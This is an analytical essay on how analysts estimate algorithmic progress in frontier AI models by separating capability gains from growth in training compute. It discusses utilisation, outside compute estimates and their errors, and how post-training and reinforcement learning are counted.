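GPT-4.5 was one of the largest models of its time, but it never led the index because OpenAI's o1 had scored 2.28 two months earlier. GPT-5 led with less compute than either of the others. A series of the largest runs therefore shows compute rising from GPT-4.5 to Grok 4, while the leading model's compute fell over the same months.

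GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with a similar score and roughly a fifth of the training compute. Someone looking for newer models that match older ones could interpret this as a fivefold efficiency gain in one month, which would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million times, in a year. Ho and colleagues warn against this mistake, and Epoch AI treats such results as obvious outliers.

The calculation goes wrong because it treats a difference between two companies as a change over time. OpenAI had been working on its recipe since long before July 2025, and xAI had a different one, so the fivefold difference did not arise in the month between the releases. That month is just the gap between two product launches, and raising the ratio to the twelfth power turns this accident of timing into an enormous annual rate.

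Comparing models from a single developer does not solve the problem. GPT-5 scores 0.56 units above GPT-4.5, which at a slope of 0.168 is a 28-fold increase in effective compute within six months. Training compute fell over that period, so the residual is more than 28x, or at least 780x a year. OpenAI had moved to a new way of training, and a jump like this over such a short interval is weak evidence for a yearly rate. Fitting a trend through many models over several years, as Ho and colleagues do, spreads the jump over a longer period.

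Epoch AI attributes OpenAI's decision to the returns to post-training. Until 2024, most large language models used about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training. Around September 2024, the techniques behind reasoning models made tripling post-training compute at least as beneficial as tripling pre-training compute, at far lower cost. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, the new techniques could match a model's performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, a model that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could be matched with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

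OpenAI could in principle have applied these techniques to GPT-4.5, or post-trained a smaller model until its total compute matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Scaling up post-training takes high-quality, human-designed training tasks and many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure, since Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that he believed OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and considered this a disaster. These are outsiders' inferences, and OpenAI may have had other reasons, such as the cost of running a larger model for its users.

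GPT-5's smaller final run does not mean that it took less compute to develop. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of OpenAI's projected spending, that the company's spending on research and development compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Experiments help developers find better recipes, but by convention the subtraction counts only the final training run, so the effect of experiments appears in the residual even though they use a great deal of compute.

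In September 2025 Epoch AI expected the decline in training compute to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing the compute for reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace post-training would soon take up a large part of the whole compute budget, and tripling it would take nearly as much compute as tripling the entire run. Probably within little more than a year, developers would no longer be able to improve models with little extra compute, and training compute would return to its earlier trend. Epoch AI therefore thought GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, though a shortage of good data or training tasks could prevent this. It also doubted that the faster growth would last long.

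As late as February 2026, Epoch AI wrote that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. GPT-6 Astra has since taken first place on the index with an ECI of 166, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A high score does not show whether the prediction about compute was right.

### Money, chips and operations

A developer can buy more operations by spending more or by getting more for each dollar. The growth in training compute splits into three terms:

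$$\Delta\ln F = \Delta\ln S + \Delta\ln P + \Delta\ln U$$

Here $S$ is spending on the training run, $P$ is the peak number of operations a dollar of hardware can deliver, and $U$ is utilisation, the share of that peak the run achieves. A larger cluster or a longer run raises $S$.

All three terms belong to compute growth, so cheaper chips raise the number of operations without changing the residual. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models has risen by 3.5x a year and that performance per dollar has risen by 1.49x a year since 2023. Together these give 5.2x, close to the measured 5x. The match is partly luck, since the periods differ and performance per dollar has improved unevenly. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then about doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Genewein and colleagues put growth in spending at 2.5x and growth in compute at only 3.75x.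 Most of the growth in compute has come from spending. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* identifies larger numbers of chips per cluster as the most important driver since 2018.

An analyst who subtracted the growth in cost instead of the growth in operations would estimate algorithmic progress at about 7.5x a year instead of 5.3x, because the estimate would include the effect of cheaper hardware.

A small project called nanochat shows how much the two measures can differ. Its creator, Andrej Karpathy, reports that it matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after $73 of training. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train, so the cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, offers a rough breakdown of this fall: 6x from cheaper hardware, 2.5x from running the hardware better, 5x from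 better learning algorithms and 8x from better data. These factors were chosen to multiply to 600 and not checked in detail. Only the better algorithms and data reduce the number of operations, by 40x in total, or 1.7x a year.

### Utilisation

Chips in large training runs operate well below their specified peak speed because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The more chips a cluster has, the harder it is to keep them all busy. Engineers put a great deal of effort into this, but subtracting compute growth mostly hides their work. If a company doubles its chips and its engineers keep utilisation constant, the company performs twice as many operations, which an outsider records as a doubling of compute with no algorithmic progress.

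GPT-4.5 needed work of this kind. In remarks quoted in the web notes *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, says no single cluster was large enough. The company had to train across several, which meant changing the software it had used for GPT-4. This work appears in the data as GPT-4.5's larger compute figure.

The February 2026 post warns that developers may count the same work twice. In its example, a company runs its chips at 60% utilisation and then buys more chips. Utilisation falls to 40% until engineers restore it to 60%, which they might reasonably call a 1.5x gain in efficiency. If the company had doubled its chips, its operations would have doubled once utilisation returned to 60%. Multiplying that doubling by 1.5 would wrongly give a threefold increase.

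The author suspects that this explains part of an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving by about 4x a year. Amodei included gains from running models more efficiently on their hardware, and he said that new generations of hardware have the same effect. Multiplying his 4x by growth in training compute would therefore count some improvements twice, though outsiders can't tell how much. The author has no experience training language models and offers this explanation as a guess.

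The size of these engineering gains is disputed. An early version of the post put them at up to 20x. One reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, put them at about 2x and listed utilisation figures published by large training projects. Nvidia's Megatron-LM reached 30% on a single chip in 2019, and Google's PaLM reached 46% on about 6,000 chips in 2022. In 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 38% to 43% on 16,000 chips, and the MegaScale system reached 55% on 12,000. Llama 4 reached 39% on 32,000 chips in 2025. The highest figure is less than twice the lowest, and the latest is no better than several earlier ones.

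The two sides are partly measuring different things. The revised post keeps the 20x only for improving a careless first implementation on fixed hardware, and suggests that perhaps 3x remains to be gained many months later. The reply compares each year's large runs with those of earlier years, which used different chips and clusters. The reply's comparison is the relevant one for the subtraction, and the revised post agrees that utilisation has stayed roughly constant on that measure. It adds that utilisation gains are limited because utilisation cannot exceed 100%.

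Utilisation can still inflate the residual when an analyst estimates training compute from the number of chips and the length of the run, and assumes a fixed utilisation. The compute figure would then leave out any real improvement in utilisation, which would be mistaken for a better training recipe. A rise from 30% to 55% over five years would multiply the residual by about 1.13 a year, far less than the difference between following the largest models and following the best ones.

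## What is known about the compute of closed models

Analysts who subtract compute growth for closed models rely on outsiders' estimates. Some are probably right to within a factor of three, but others could be wrong by a factor of thirty. The largest public collection is Epoch AI's *AI models*, a database of more than 3,500 systems. Epoch's staff copy the training compute from a publication where they can, and otherwise estimate it from developers' disclosures, news reports or leaks.

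### Estimating compute from outside

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for the database, gives counting operations directly as the preferred method. A language model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to process one token. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so the formula for training compute is six times parameters times tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters used for each token count. Developers of closed models usually withhold both the parameter count and the amount of training data, so this method rarely works for those models.

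The next best method uses the hardware:

$$F = N \times P \times t \times U$$

The compute of a training run can be estimated as $N \times P \times t \times U$, where $N$ is the number of chips, $P$ is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, $t$ is the length of the run in seconds and $U$ is the utilisation. OpenAI wrote that its 2020 model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 days of work on a single Nvidia V100 chip. Epoch AI multiplied this by the chip's peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and by an assumed utilisation of 30%, and got 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Large training runs typically reach 30% to 50% utilisation. At 50%, the estimate would be about 1.7 times as high.

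Epoch AI also had to guess how precisely ImageGPT's chips stored numbers. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, and the database counts every operation equally, whatever the length of the numbers. Nvidia's H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit ones, so the total for the same chips running for the same time can differ by a factor of two depending on the assumed precision.

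An analyst who doesn't know the number of chips can estimate it from a site's electricity supply. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's power by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other overheads. An H100, rated at 700 watts, therefore needs about 1,400 watts, and a 300-megawatt site could run about 220,000 of them. The LessWrong discussion *My picture of the present in AI* contains a similar calculation for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model nicknamed Spud. It treats 300 megawatts as about 200,000 H100s, assumes that they ran for three months at 40% utilisation, and arrives at 1.3 × 10²⁷ 8-bit operations. The 300 megawatts is the weakest input, because each company had one to two gigawatts in late 2025 and outsiders do not know how much of it went to one training run.

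Training cost can be used to estimate compute when the number of chips and the training time are unknown. Anthropic told a writer, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. Suppose the cost was between $20 million and $50 million, and an hour on one chip cost $2.50 to $3.50. Anthropic would then have bought 6 to 20 million chip-hours. If the chips were H100s at 30% to 50% utilisation, the run used between 6 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The highest estimate is about six times the lowest, even though the cost figure came from Anthropic.

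Extending a trend is the least reliable way to estimate a closed model's compute. Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP if OpenAI had continued the pattern of earlier GPT models. By Epoch AI's figures, it used about 10²⁶ FLOP.

### How large the errors are

Epoch AI gives each entry one of three labels, which it defines as 90% intervals.

| Label | Error in either direction | Typical case |
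|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3x | The developer reports the compute, or the estimate requires only a guess at utilisation |
| Likely | 10x | Another detail is missing, such as the number format |
| Speculative | 31x | Credible ranges replace unreported hardware and training time |

GPT-4 is in the last group. Its estimate relies on second-hand reports that give a rough idea of the hardware and the length of the run. The estimate could be off by a factor of 31 in either direction, so the top of the interval is nearly a thousand times the bottom. The label describes the least certain of three quantities (training compute, parameter count and dataset size), so for some models it overstates the error in the compute.

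Outsiders seldom learn how far off their compute estimates were, but a disclosure from Anthropic allowed a check in December 2026. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Claude Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, then disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Nesov thinks that some of the Opus 4 models are probably among them, which would make his guess at least three times too high.

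In a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, he attributes the gap to ordinary unknowns. Anthropic may have used 16-bit numbers where he had assumed 8-bit ones, run its chips at about 40% of capacity instead of 60% to 70%, and trained on half as many tokens per parameter. He now guesses that the run took the equivalent of 25,000 H100s, down from 50,000. His earlier estimate was careful, but he had no access to the company, and he missed by more than a Confident label allows.

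### Estimates that start from benchmark scores

When nothing is known about a closed model's hardware or data, Epoch AI can estimate its compute from its benchmark scores. Staff collect models with known compute, such as Llama 3, and fit a curve for each benchmark relating score to compute. They then use each curve to find the compute that matches the closed model's score. They check the result by holding back some scores, and combine it with any information about the developer's chips.

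Epoch AI used this approach for leading language models released in 2024. It restricted the comparison to models about as efficient as the Llama 3 family or better, which makes the estimate more accurate if the closed model also meets that standard. If the closed model's recipe is four times as efficient as the comparison group's, the method will estimate four times the compute actually used, and the better recipe will appear in the data as a larger training run.

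Such estimates cannot reveal algorithmic progress because they already contain an assumption about it. The problem is easiest to see with a straight line. Suppose that an analyst estimates compute from $C = k'\ln F + b'$, fitted to a reference group of models, and then performs the subtraction with a slope of $k$. The estimated growth in compute is $\Delta C/k'$, so the residual is

$$\frac{\Delta C}{k} - \frac{\Delta C}{k'}$$

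If the two slopes are equal, the residual is zero, whatever the developers did. With $k = 0.168$ from the Llama families and $k' = 0.22$ from all models with compute estimates, a rise of 0.55 units gives a residual of 2.2x, even if the developers did not increase their compute at all. Changing the reference group from one model to the next would change the residual, but only by adding the analyst's own view of how much recipes had improved.

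Epoch AI warns researchers to exclude these entries from any analysis of benchmarks and compute, and its database records the method behind each estimate so that researchers can identify them. The estimate for GPT-4 is uncertain but not circular, because it comes from reports about hardware. Removing the circular entries excludes some of the leading models of 2024, when reasoning models were beginning to appear.

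### How an error carries into the yearly rate

The subtraction uses the ratio between the compute of the last model and the compute of the first. Let $E$ be the growth in effective compute over $T$ years and $G$ the estimated growth in training compute. The yearly residual is

$$r = \left(\frac{E}{G}\right)^{1/T}$$

If the last model used $m$ times as much compute as the estimate, the true growth is $mG$ and the true residual is $r$ divided by $m^{1/T}$. If it used $1/m$ of the estimate, the true residual is $r$ multiplied by $m^{1/T}$.

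| Error in the last model's compute | Over one year | Over two years | Over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3x | 1.7x | 1.3x |
| 10x | 10x | 3.2x | 1.8x |
| 31x | 31x | 5.6x | 2.4x |

An error in the first model's compute has the same effect in the opposite direction. GPT-5 came about 2.4 years after GPT-4, so a 31x error in GPT-4's compute would change the yearly residual by a factor of 4.2. Errors in the two models' compute cancel if they have the same cause, such as assuming twice the true utilisation for both. Independent errors widen the uncertainty instead, so two independent 3x intervals combine into one of about 4.7x.

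Fitting a trend through several models slightly reduces the effect of an error in one model's compute estimate. With five models released a year apart, a 3x error in the estimate for the last one changes the fitted yearly growth rate by a factor of 1.25, compared with 1.32 if the analyst uses only the first and last models.

A longer period reduces the effect of a bad compute estimate but not of a wrong slope, because the slope is applied to every year's rise in the index. A long period also averages fast and slow years together. Testing whether recipes have improved faster since 2024 requires comparing short periods, where the errors in compute are largest.

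### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 13 months later. GPT-5 is fixed at 150 on the ECI, and Lee puts Astra at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. At the Llama slope, a tenfold increase in training compute corresponds to a gain of about 9.2 to 11.4 points, so a 16-point gain corresponds to between 25x and 55x more effective compute.

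As of early October 2026, there seems to be no documented estimate of the training compute of any closed frontier model released that year. The calculation can still show how much algorithmic progress each possible amount of compute growth would imply.

| Growth in training compute, GPT-5 to Astra | Residual over the 13 months | Residual per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 25x to 55x | 20x to 40x |
| 5x | 5x to 11x | 4x to 9x |
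| 25x | 1x to 2x | 1x to 2x |

The whole 16-point rise could therefore come from a larger training run, or the training recipe could have improved faster than almost any published rate. We can't tell which from the index alone. Error in the index matters less than this uncertainty, because a three-point mistake in Astra's score would change effective compute by about a factor of two.

Press reports narrow the range a little. According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips in Abilene, Texas, for 90 to 120 days. The article does not name the chips. If they were GB200-generation chips, with a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and ran at 30% to 50% utilisation, 100,000 of them would have performed between 6 × 10²⁶ and 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. If they were H100s, the total would be 2.5 times lower.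 The article's cost estimate of $500 million to $1 billion cannot be used to check these totals independently, because it is the same number of chips and days multiplied by an hourly price.

If GPT-5 used 10²⁶ FLOP, the GB200 figures imply compute growth of 6x to 13x and a residual of roughly 2x to 9x over the 13 months. This residual range is plausible and includes the 6x that Ho and colleagues found for earlier years. But it depends on a press report, an unconfirmed chip type and an uncertain estimate of GPT-5's compute. A 3x error in that estimate would widen the range to between 0.6x and 28x, and a residual below 1x would mean that the recipe had become worse.

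The estimate also depends on the slope. Cunningham and colleagues used a steeper one, 15 points per tenfold increase in effective compute, which makes 16 points equivalent to only about 12x more effective compute. If training compute grew 6x to 13x, that leaves a factor of 0.9x to 2x for the recipe.

Informal guesses for other closed models are similar. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* suggests about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly for GPT-5.5. This equals the result of the 300-megawatt calculation, so it should not count as separate evidence. Nesov's Opus guess was too high, and these could be too.

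### What the missing models do to the estimates

Removing models with unknown compute skews the sample toward open developers, because Epoch AI says that its coverage depends on what companies and researchers make public. The slope $k$, for example, comes only from Meta's models, so calculating residuals for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google requires assuming that extra compute helps their models just as much. If a closed developer's recipe gains more from scale, the true slope for its models is higher, and the subtraction wrongly attributes some of the gains from compute to the recipe.

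Small models are also under-represented. Epoch AI expects models well below the frontier to be less likely to meet its inclusion criteria or to have public documentation. The most efficient recipes may first appear in these smaller models.

The missing models cause a different problem when researchers track the least compute that any model has needed to reach a fixed score. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model with a usable compute estimate to reach one such score. OpenAI's o1 had probably reached it about two months earlier, but there was no good estimate of its compute. If o1 used less compute than Grok 3, the record should have started lower and fallen more slowly since then, so leaving out closed models would exaggerate progress.

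Missing closed models can make progress look too fast or too slow, depending on whether they belong at the start or the end of the record. The opposing view is that they usually make it look too slow, which is plausible because closed developers may have the most efficient recipes. Suppose the first recorded model at some capability level used 10 units of compute and the best recorded model a year later used 1, a fall of 10x. If a missing model had reached that level at the start with 3 units, the true fall would be 3x. If a missing model had instead reached it at the end with 0.3 units, the true fall would be 33x.

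For o1, the first argument looks stronger. IT之家 reports that o1 and GPT-4o had the same pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so o1's pre-training was probably no more ambitious than GPT-4o's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also supports this argument. It came out about a week after Grok 3 and scored at a similar level, but seems to have used much less compute. Grok 4 and GPT-5 show a similar gap between two companies' recipes. But one case at one level can't establish the direction for the whole dataset, because each level has its own first model.

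### Evidence that could narrow the range

A developer could settle most of this by publishing the type and number of its chips, the length of the run, the number format and the utilisation. Epoch AI would then rate the estimate as Confident, because it would require no assumptions. Epoch AI would also need to know what the run included. Its database adds the compute of any pre-trained model that a developer built on, but records fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) in a separate column. Two companies that report their reinforcement learning differently could therefore end up with figures that are not comparable.

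Even without an exact figure, an upper or lower limit on a model's compute is useful. If OpenAI said that Astra had used less than 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compute growth from GPT-5 would be below 3x, and the residual over the 13 months would be at least 8x at the Llama slope. A lower limit on compute would put an upper limit on the residual. Anthropic has given an upper limit on compute for most of its 2026 models, without naming them.

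Evidence about data centres gives looser limits on training compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* records that OpenAI disclosed capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks these figures probably cover only the power of the computing equipment. If so, 1.9 gigawatts could run servers holding about 1.5 million H100 chips. Using all of them for one three-month training run at 40% utilisation would give nearly 5 × 10²⁷ operations.

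This is four to eight times the Astra estimate, so it rules out very little, and newer chips would raise it because they do more work per watt. Epoch AI puts the world's working stock at the end of 2025 at about 16 million H100 equivalents, and OpenAI's share of 10% to 15% would be 1.6 to 2.4 million. The two methods agree reasonably well on how much compute OpenAI had. Neither shows how much of it one training run used, and that share can change quickly, as GPT-5's smaller run showed. Evidence that a particular cluster had worked on a single job for a known number of days would be far more useful than a better figure for total capacity.

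In November 2026 OpenAI published the pre-training loss of its models, which developers had rarely shared. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi welcomes the disclosure but points out that the measure covers only pre-training, and that companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Loss has the same weakness as a benchmark score for estimating compute, since a low loss can come from a large training run or a good training recipe. An analyst who infers compute from loss therefore has to assume how good the recipe was.

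If developers published loss together with compute, analysts could measure improvements in pre-training recipes without using the index. If a closed developer published loss, scores and compute for several sizes of model trained with one recipe, analysts could also calculate a slope for that developer, which would replace the one taken from Meta's 2023 and 2024 models.

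## Whether post-training gains count as algorithmic

Post-training now includes a lot of reinforcement learning, which takes compute but also relies on techniques that developers only learned to use at scale in 2024. Whether the gains count as compute growth or algorithmic progress is a matter of convention, and the convention varies across published estimates.

### Three conventions

An analyst can subtract only the growth in pre-training compute, which leaves all gains from post-training in the residual, however much compute the developer spent on them. The analyst can instead subtract the growth in all training compute, including reinforcement learning, or give post-training its own term, separate from both pre-training compute and the pre-training recipe.

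Suppose a developer's old model used 10 units of compute for pre-training and 1 for reinforcement learning. Its new model used 20 units for each, and the index implies that effective compute grew 20x. Pre-training compute doubled, so dividing by that growth alone leaves a residual of 10x. Total training compute grew from 11 units to 40, or about 3.6x, so dividing by that instead leaves a residual of 5.5x.

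Giving post-training its own term requires another measurement. Suppose the developer also applies the old post-training to the new pre-trained model and finds that effective compute has grown only 4x. Doubling the pre-training compute explains 2x of that, and a better pre-training recipe explains the other 2x. The new post-training accounts for the remaining 5x.

| Convention | Compute growth subtracted | What is left |
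|---|---|---|
| Pre-training compute only | 2x | 10x |
| All training compute | 3.6x | 5.5x |
| Separate post-training term | 2x | 2x for the pre-training recipe, 5x for post-training |

The 5x figure still reflects both a 20-fold increase in reinforcement-learning compute and any improvement in the methods. Separating the two requires an estimate of how much the extra compute alone raises capability.

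The best convention depends on the question. The 10x figure would mislead a forecaster who wants to know how fast AI would improve if compute stopped growing, because part of the gain came from growth in reinforcement-learning compute, which would stop too. It is less misleading for someone who expects reinforcement-learning compute to keep growing at its past rate.

Subtracting all training compute has a different weakness, because it treats an operation spent on reinforcement learning as equal to one spent on pre-training. The slope $k$ comes from Meta's Llama models, built when developers typically spent about 100 times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. $k$ therefore gives almost no information about the return on reinforcement learning.

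Some researchers would leave post-training out of the efficiency calculation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* classes reinforcement learning from human feedback, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, as important changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". Yet a smaller model with good post-training can match a larger one without it, and the difference in size is a kind of efficiency gain. Very large gains are hard to measure this way because the larger model may be impossible to build. There isn't enough text for a pre-training run many orders of magnitude beyond today's largest.

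### Which convention the published estimates follow

The 2024 estimate of 3x a year by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues excludes post-training because it is based on pre-training compute and on how well models predict text.

The 6x estimate from Ho and colleagues is harder to classify. They intended to count the compute of the final training run, which would include reinforcement learning. Post-training raises the benchmark scores they use to measure capability, but developers publish so little about post-training compute that most of the available figures reflect pre-training. The estimate therefore includes some post-training gains without all the compute that produced them, which puts it close to the pre-training-only convention. In his newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho describes two other 2025 estimates as mostly pre-training for the same reason. These are Scher's estimate and the estimate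 of 3x a year by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

For models released before late 2024, it hardly matters whether the compute total includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, which might add, say, 1%. The choice matters more with each generation of reasoning models.

Ho guesses that algorithmic progress is about 10x a year, with a range of 2x to 50x, when all training compute is counted. He relies on judgement because he found too little public data to work out how fast post-training compute has grown. As a rough check, a rise of 14 points a year in the index corresponds to 17x to 33x growth in effective compute, so algorithmic progress of 10x leaves growth of about 1.7x to 3.3x a year in the leading models' training compute. That is well below 5x, but plausible if most leading models used less than three times GPT-4's compute for more than two years.

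Ho also lists three estimates of post-training gains alone. One, which he made with Arden Berg in 2025, covers the first reasoning models. In 2023, before reasoning models existed, Davidson and colleagues roughly calculated that individual post-training techniques usually improved performance as much as 5x to 30x more training compute would. Anthropic gave what it called an informal estimate of 3x a year in its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but did not explain it, and Ho doubts that it was meant seriously.

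Multiplying Anthropic's 3x by the 3x for pre-training gives 9x, close to Ho's guess of 10x. The agreement is weak evidence, because one factor is an informal estimate and the other comes from a different measure of capability. The range from Davidson and colleagues can't be converted to a yearly rate. Many post-training techniques help only with certain tasks, so two techniques worth 10x each do not necessarily produce a 100x gain on an index.

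### The gain from the first reasoning models

The most detailed public estimate is in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg. They asked how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was probably built from GPT-4o.

One analysis fitted a sigmoid relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores across OpenAI's GPT models, then used the curve to estimate how much pre-training compute would match o1's score, as a multiple of GPT-4o's. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the multiple was about 9x for o1 at its high setting. The analysis repeated the calculation for two mathematics benchmarks and for other OpenAI reasoning models, including o3.

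They also compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude, 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 and 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. This comparison assumes that 3.7 Sonnet is essentially 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which fits Anthropic's description of it as an upgraded version. Across the comparisons, the gain ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of about 10x. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from, so the choice of convention would change this estimate by at most a factor of 1.2.

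The estimate is based on few data points, and Ho and Berg were not certain which earlier model each reasoning model came from. For example, OpenAI may have built o3 from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. Their curve also mixes models with older and newer pre-training recipes, and they warn that ignoring improvements in pre-training could make the gain from reasoning look too small.

The gain also varies between benchmarks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a budget of 64,000 thinking tokens, it was four times as large on OTIS Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. On about 10% of the benchmarks with suitable pairs of models, reasoning produced almost no improvement. Reasoning helped little with GeoBench, the photograph-location test, or with a creative-writing benchmark. One likely reason is that developers can check mathematical answers automatically and train on the results, which is much harder with short stories.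 An index with more mathematics will therefore show a larger post-training gain.

The ECI gives a second estimate for the same pair. In Epoch AI's table, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129.4 and o1, released a month later, scores 142.7. At the Llama slope, this 13.3-point gap corresponds to 15x to 28x more effective compute, which is larger than the 9x on GPQA Diamond but well within the 1x to 100x range.

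DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is a better test because outsiders have estimates for both stages of its training. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1, and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, scores 139.7. The 6.6-point gap corresponds to 4x to 5x more effective compute. Reinforcement learning added about 20% to the training compute, so the residual is 4x to 5x if an analyst counts only pre-training compute and 3x to 4x if they count both stages.

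The DeepSeek comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning training either. Ho and Berg point out that V3 had learned partly from the outputs of an earlier version of R1, so V3's score may already include some of the gain from reasoning. R1 also went through supervised fine-tuning (learning from worked examples), which is not always considered part of reasoning training.

### How much compute reinforcement learning uses

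Developers rarely say how much compute they use for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* collects the public evidence for three models, and xAI has given an indication for a fourth.

| Model | Developer | Compute for reinforcement learning | Compared with pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Microsoft | Under 10²⁰ FLOP | Under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Nvidia | About 10²³ FLOP | Under 1% |
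| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | About 6 × 10²³ FLOP | About 20% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | No figure published | Roughly equal |

The figure for DeepSeek-R1 is an outside estimate that assumes the model generated about 2 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning, at a cost of about $1 million. Nvidia reported that reinforcement learning for Llama-Nemotron took 140,000 H100-hours, and Epoch AI converted this into operations by assuming 30% utilisation. The comparison for Grok 4 comes from a chart in xAI's launch video.

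The smallest figures for reinforcement-learning compute are poor guides to the leading models. Nvidia and Microsoft first trained their models on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, respectively. Their models could therefore score well after very little reinforcement learning, because another developer had already done much of it. For the same reason, an analyst cannot infer a model's reinforcement-learning compute from its benchmark scores.

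There is even less evidence on growth. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, which it had released four months earlier. Epoch AI concludes that this figure must refer to reinforcement learning compute alone. The same OpenAI chart includes an early version of o1 with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute that still scored about 25% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and a model with so little total compute could hardly have done that.

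Growth of 10x every four months would be 1,000x a year, which could not last. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both said in early 2025 that, at their rate of scaling, they would reach the limits of their computing infrastructure within one or two years. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that companies were still spending little on this stage, and that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains.

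Grok 4 shows how much the convention now matters. If xAI spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, Grok 4's total training compute was twice its pre-training compute. Compared with an older model that used almost no reinforcement learning, its residual would be twice as large if the analyst counted only pre-training. If the two models were a year apart, the estimated yearly growth factor would also double.

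### What reinforcement learning compute buys

A tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute seems to improve a model much less than a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots AIME scores against reinforcement-learning compute, and the other plots them against the compute o1 uses to answer. Both compute axes are logarithmic and cover a factor of about 100. Over that range, extra reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while extra inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%.

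The reinforcement-learning line is half as steep as the inference line, so the same gain takes twice as many orders of magnitude. Ord's rule of thumb is that scaling reinforcement learning by 10x gives about the same gain as scaling inference compute by 3x, and 10,000x about the same as 100x. OpenAI's chart for o3 fits this pattern, with four orders of magnitude of reinforcement learning raising the AIME score from about 26% to 88%.

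To compare this with pre-training, Ord uses estimates that 1,000x more inference compute is worth about 100x more training compute. Reinforcement learning would then have to grow 1,000,000x to match a 100x increase in pre-training, which was about the size of each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4. By this estimate, 10x as much reinforcement learning has the same effect as 2.2x as much pre-training. Ord explains that a model learns from every word during pre-training, whereas reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation.

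The table applies this rate to a model whose developer keeps methods and pre-training compute fixed while increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold three times.

| Reinforcement learning as a multiple of pre-training | Growth in all training compute | Residual if only pre-training counts | Residual if all training compute counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.09x | 2.2x | 2.0x |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.8x | 2.2x | 1.2x |
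| 1 to 10 | 5.5x | 2.2x | 0.4x |

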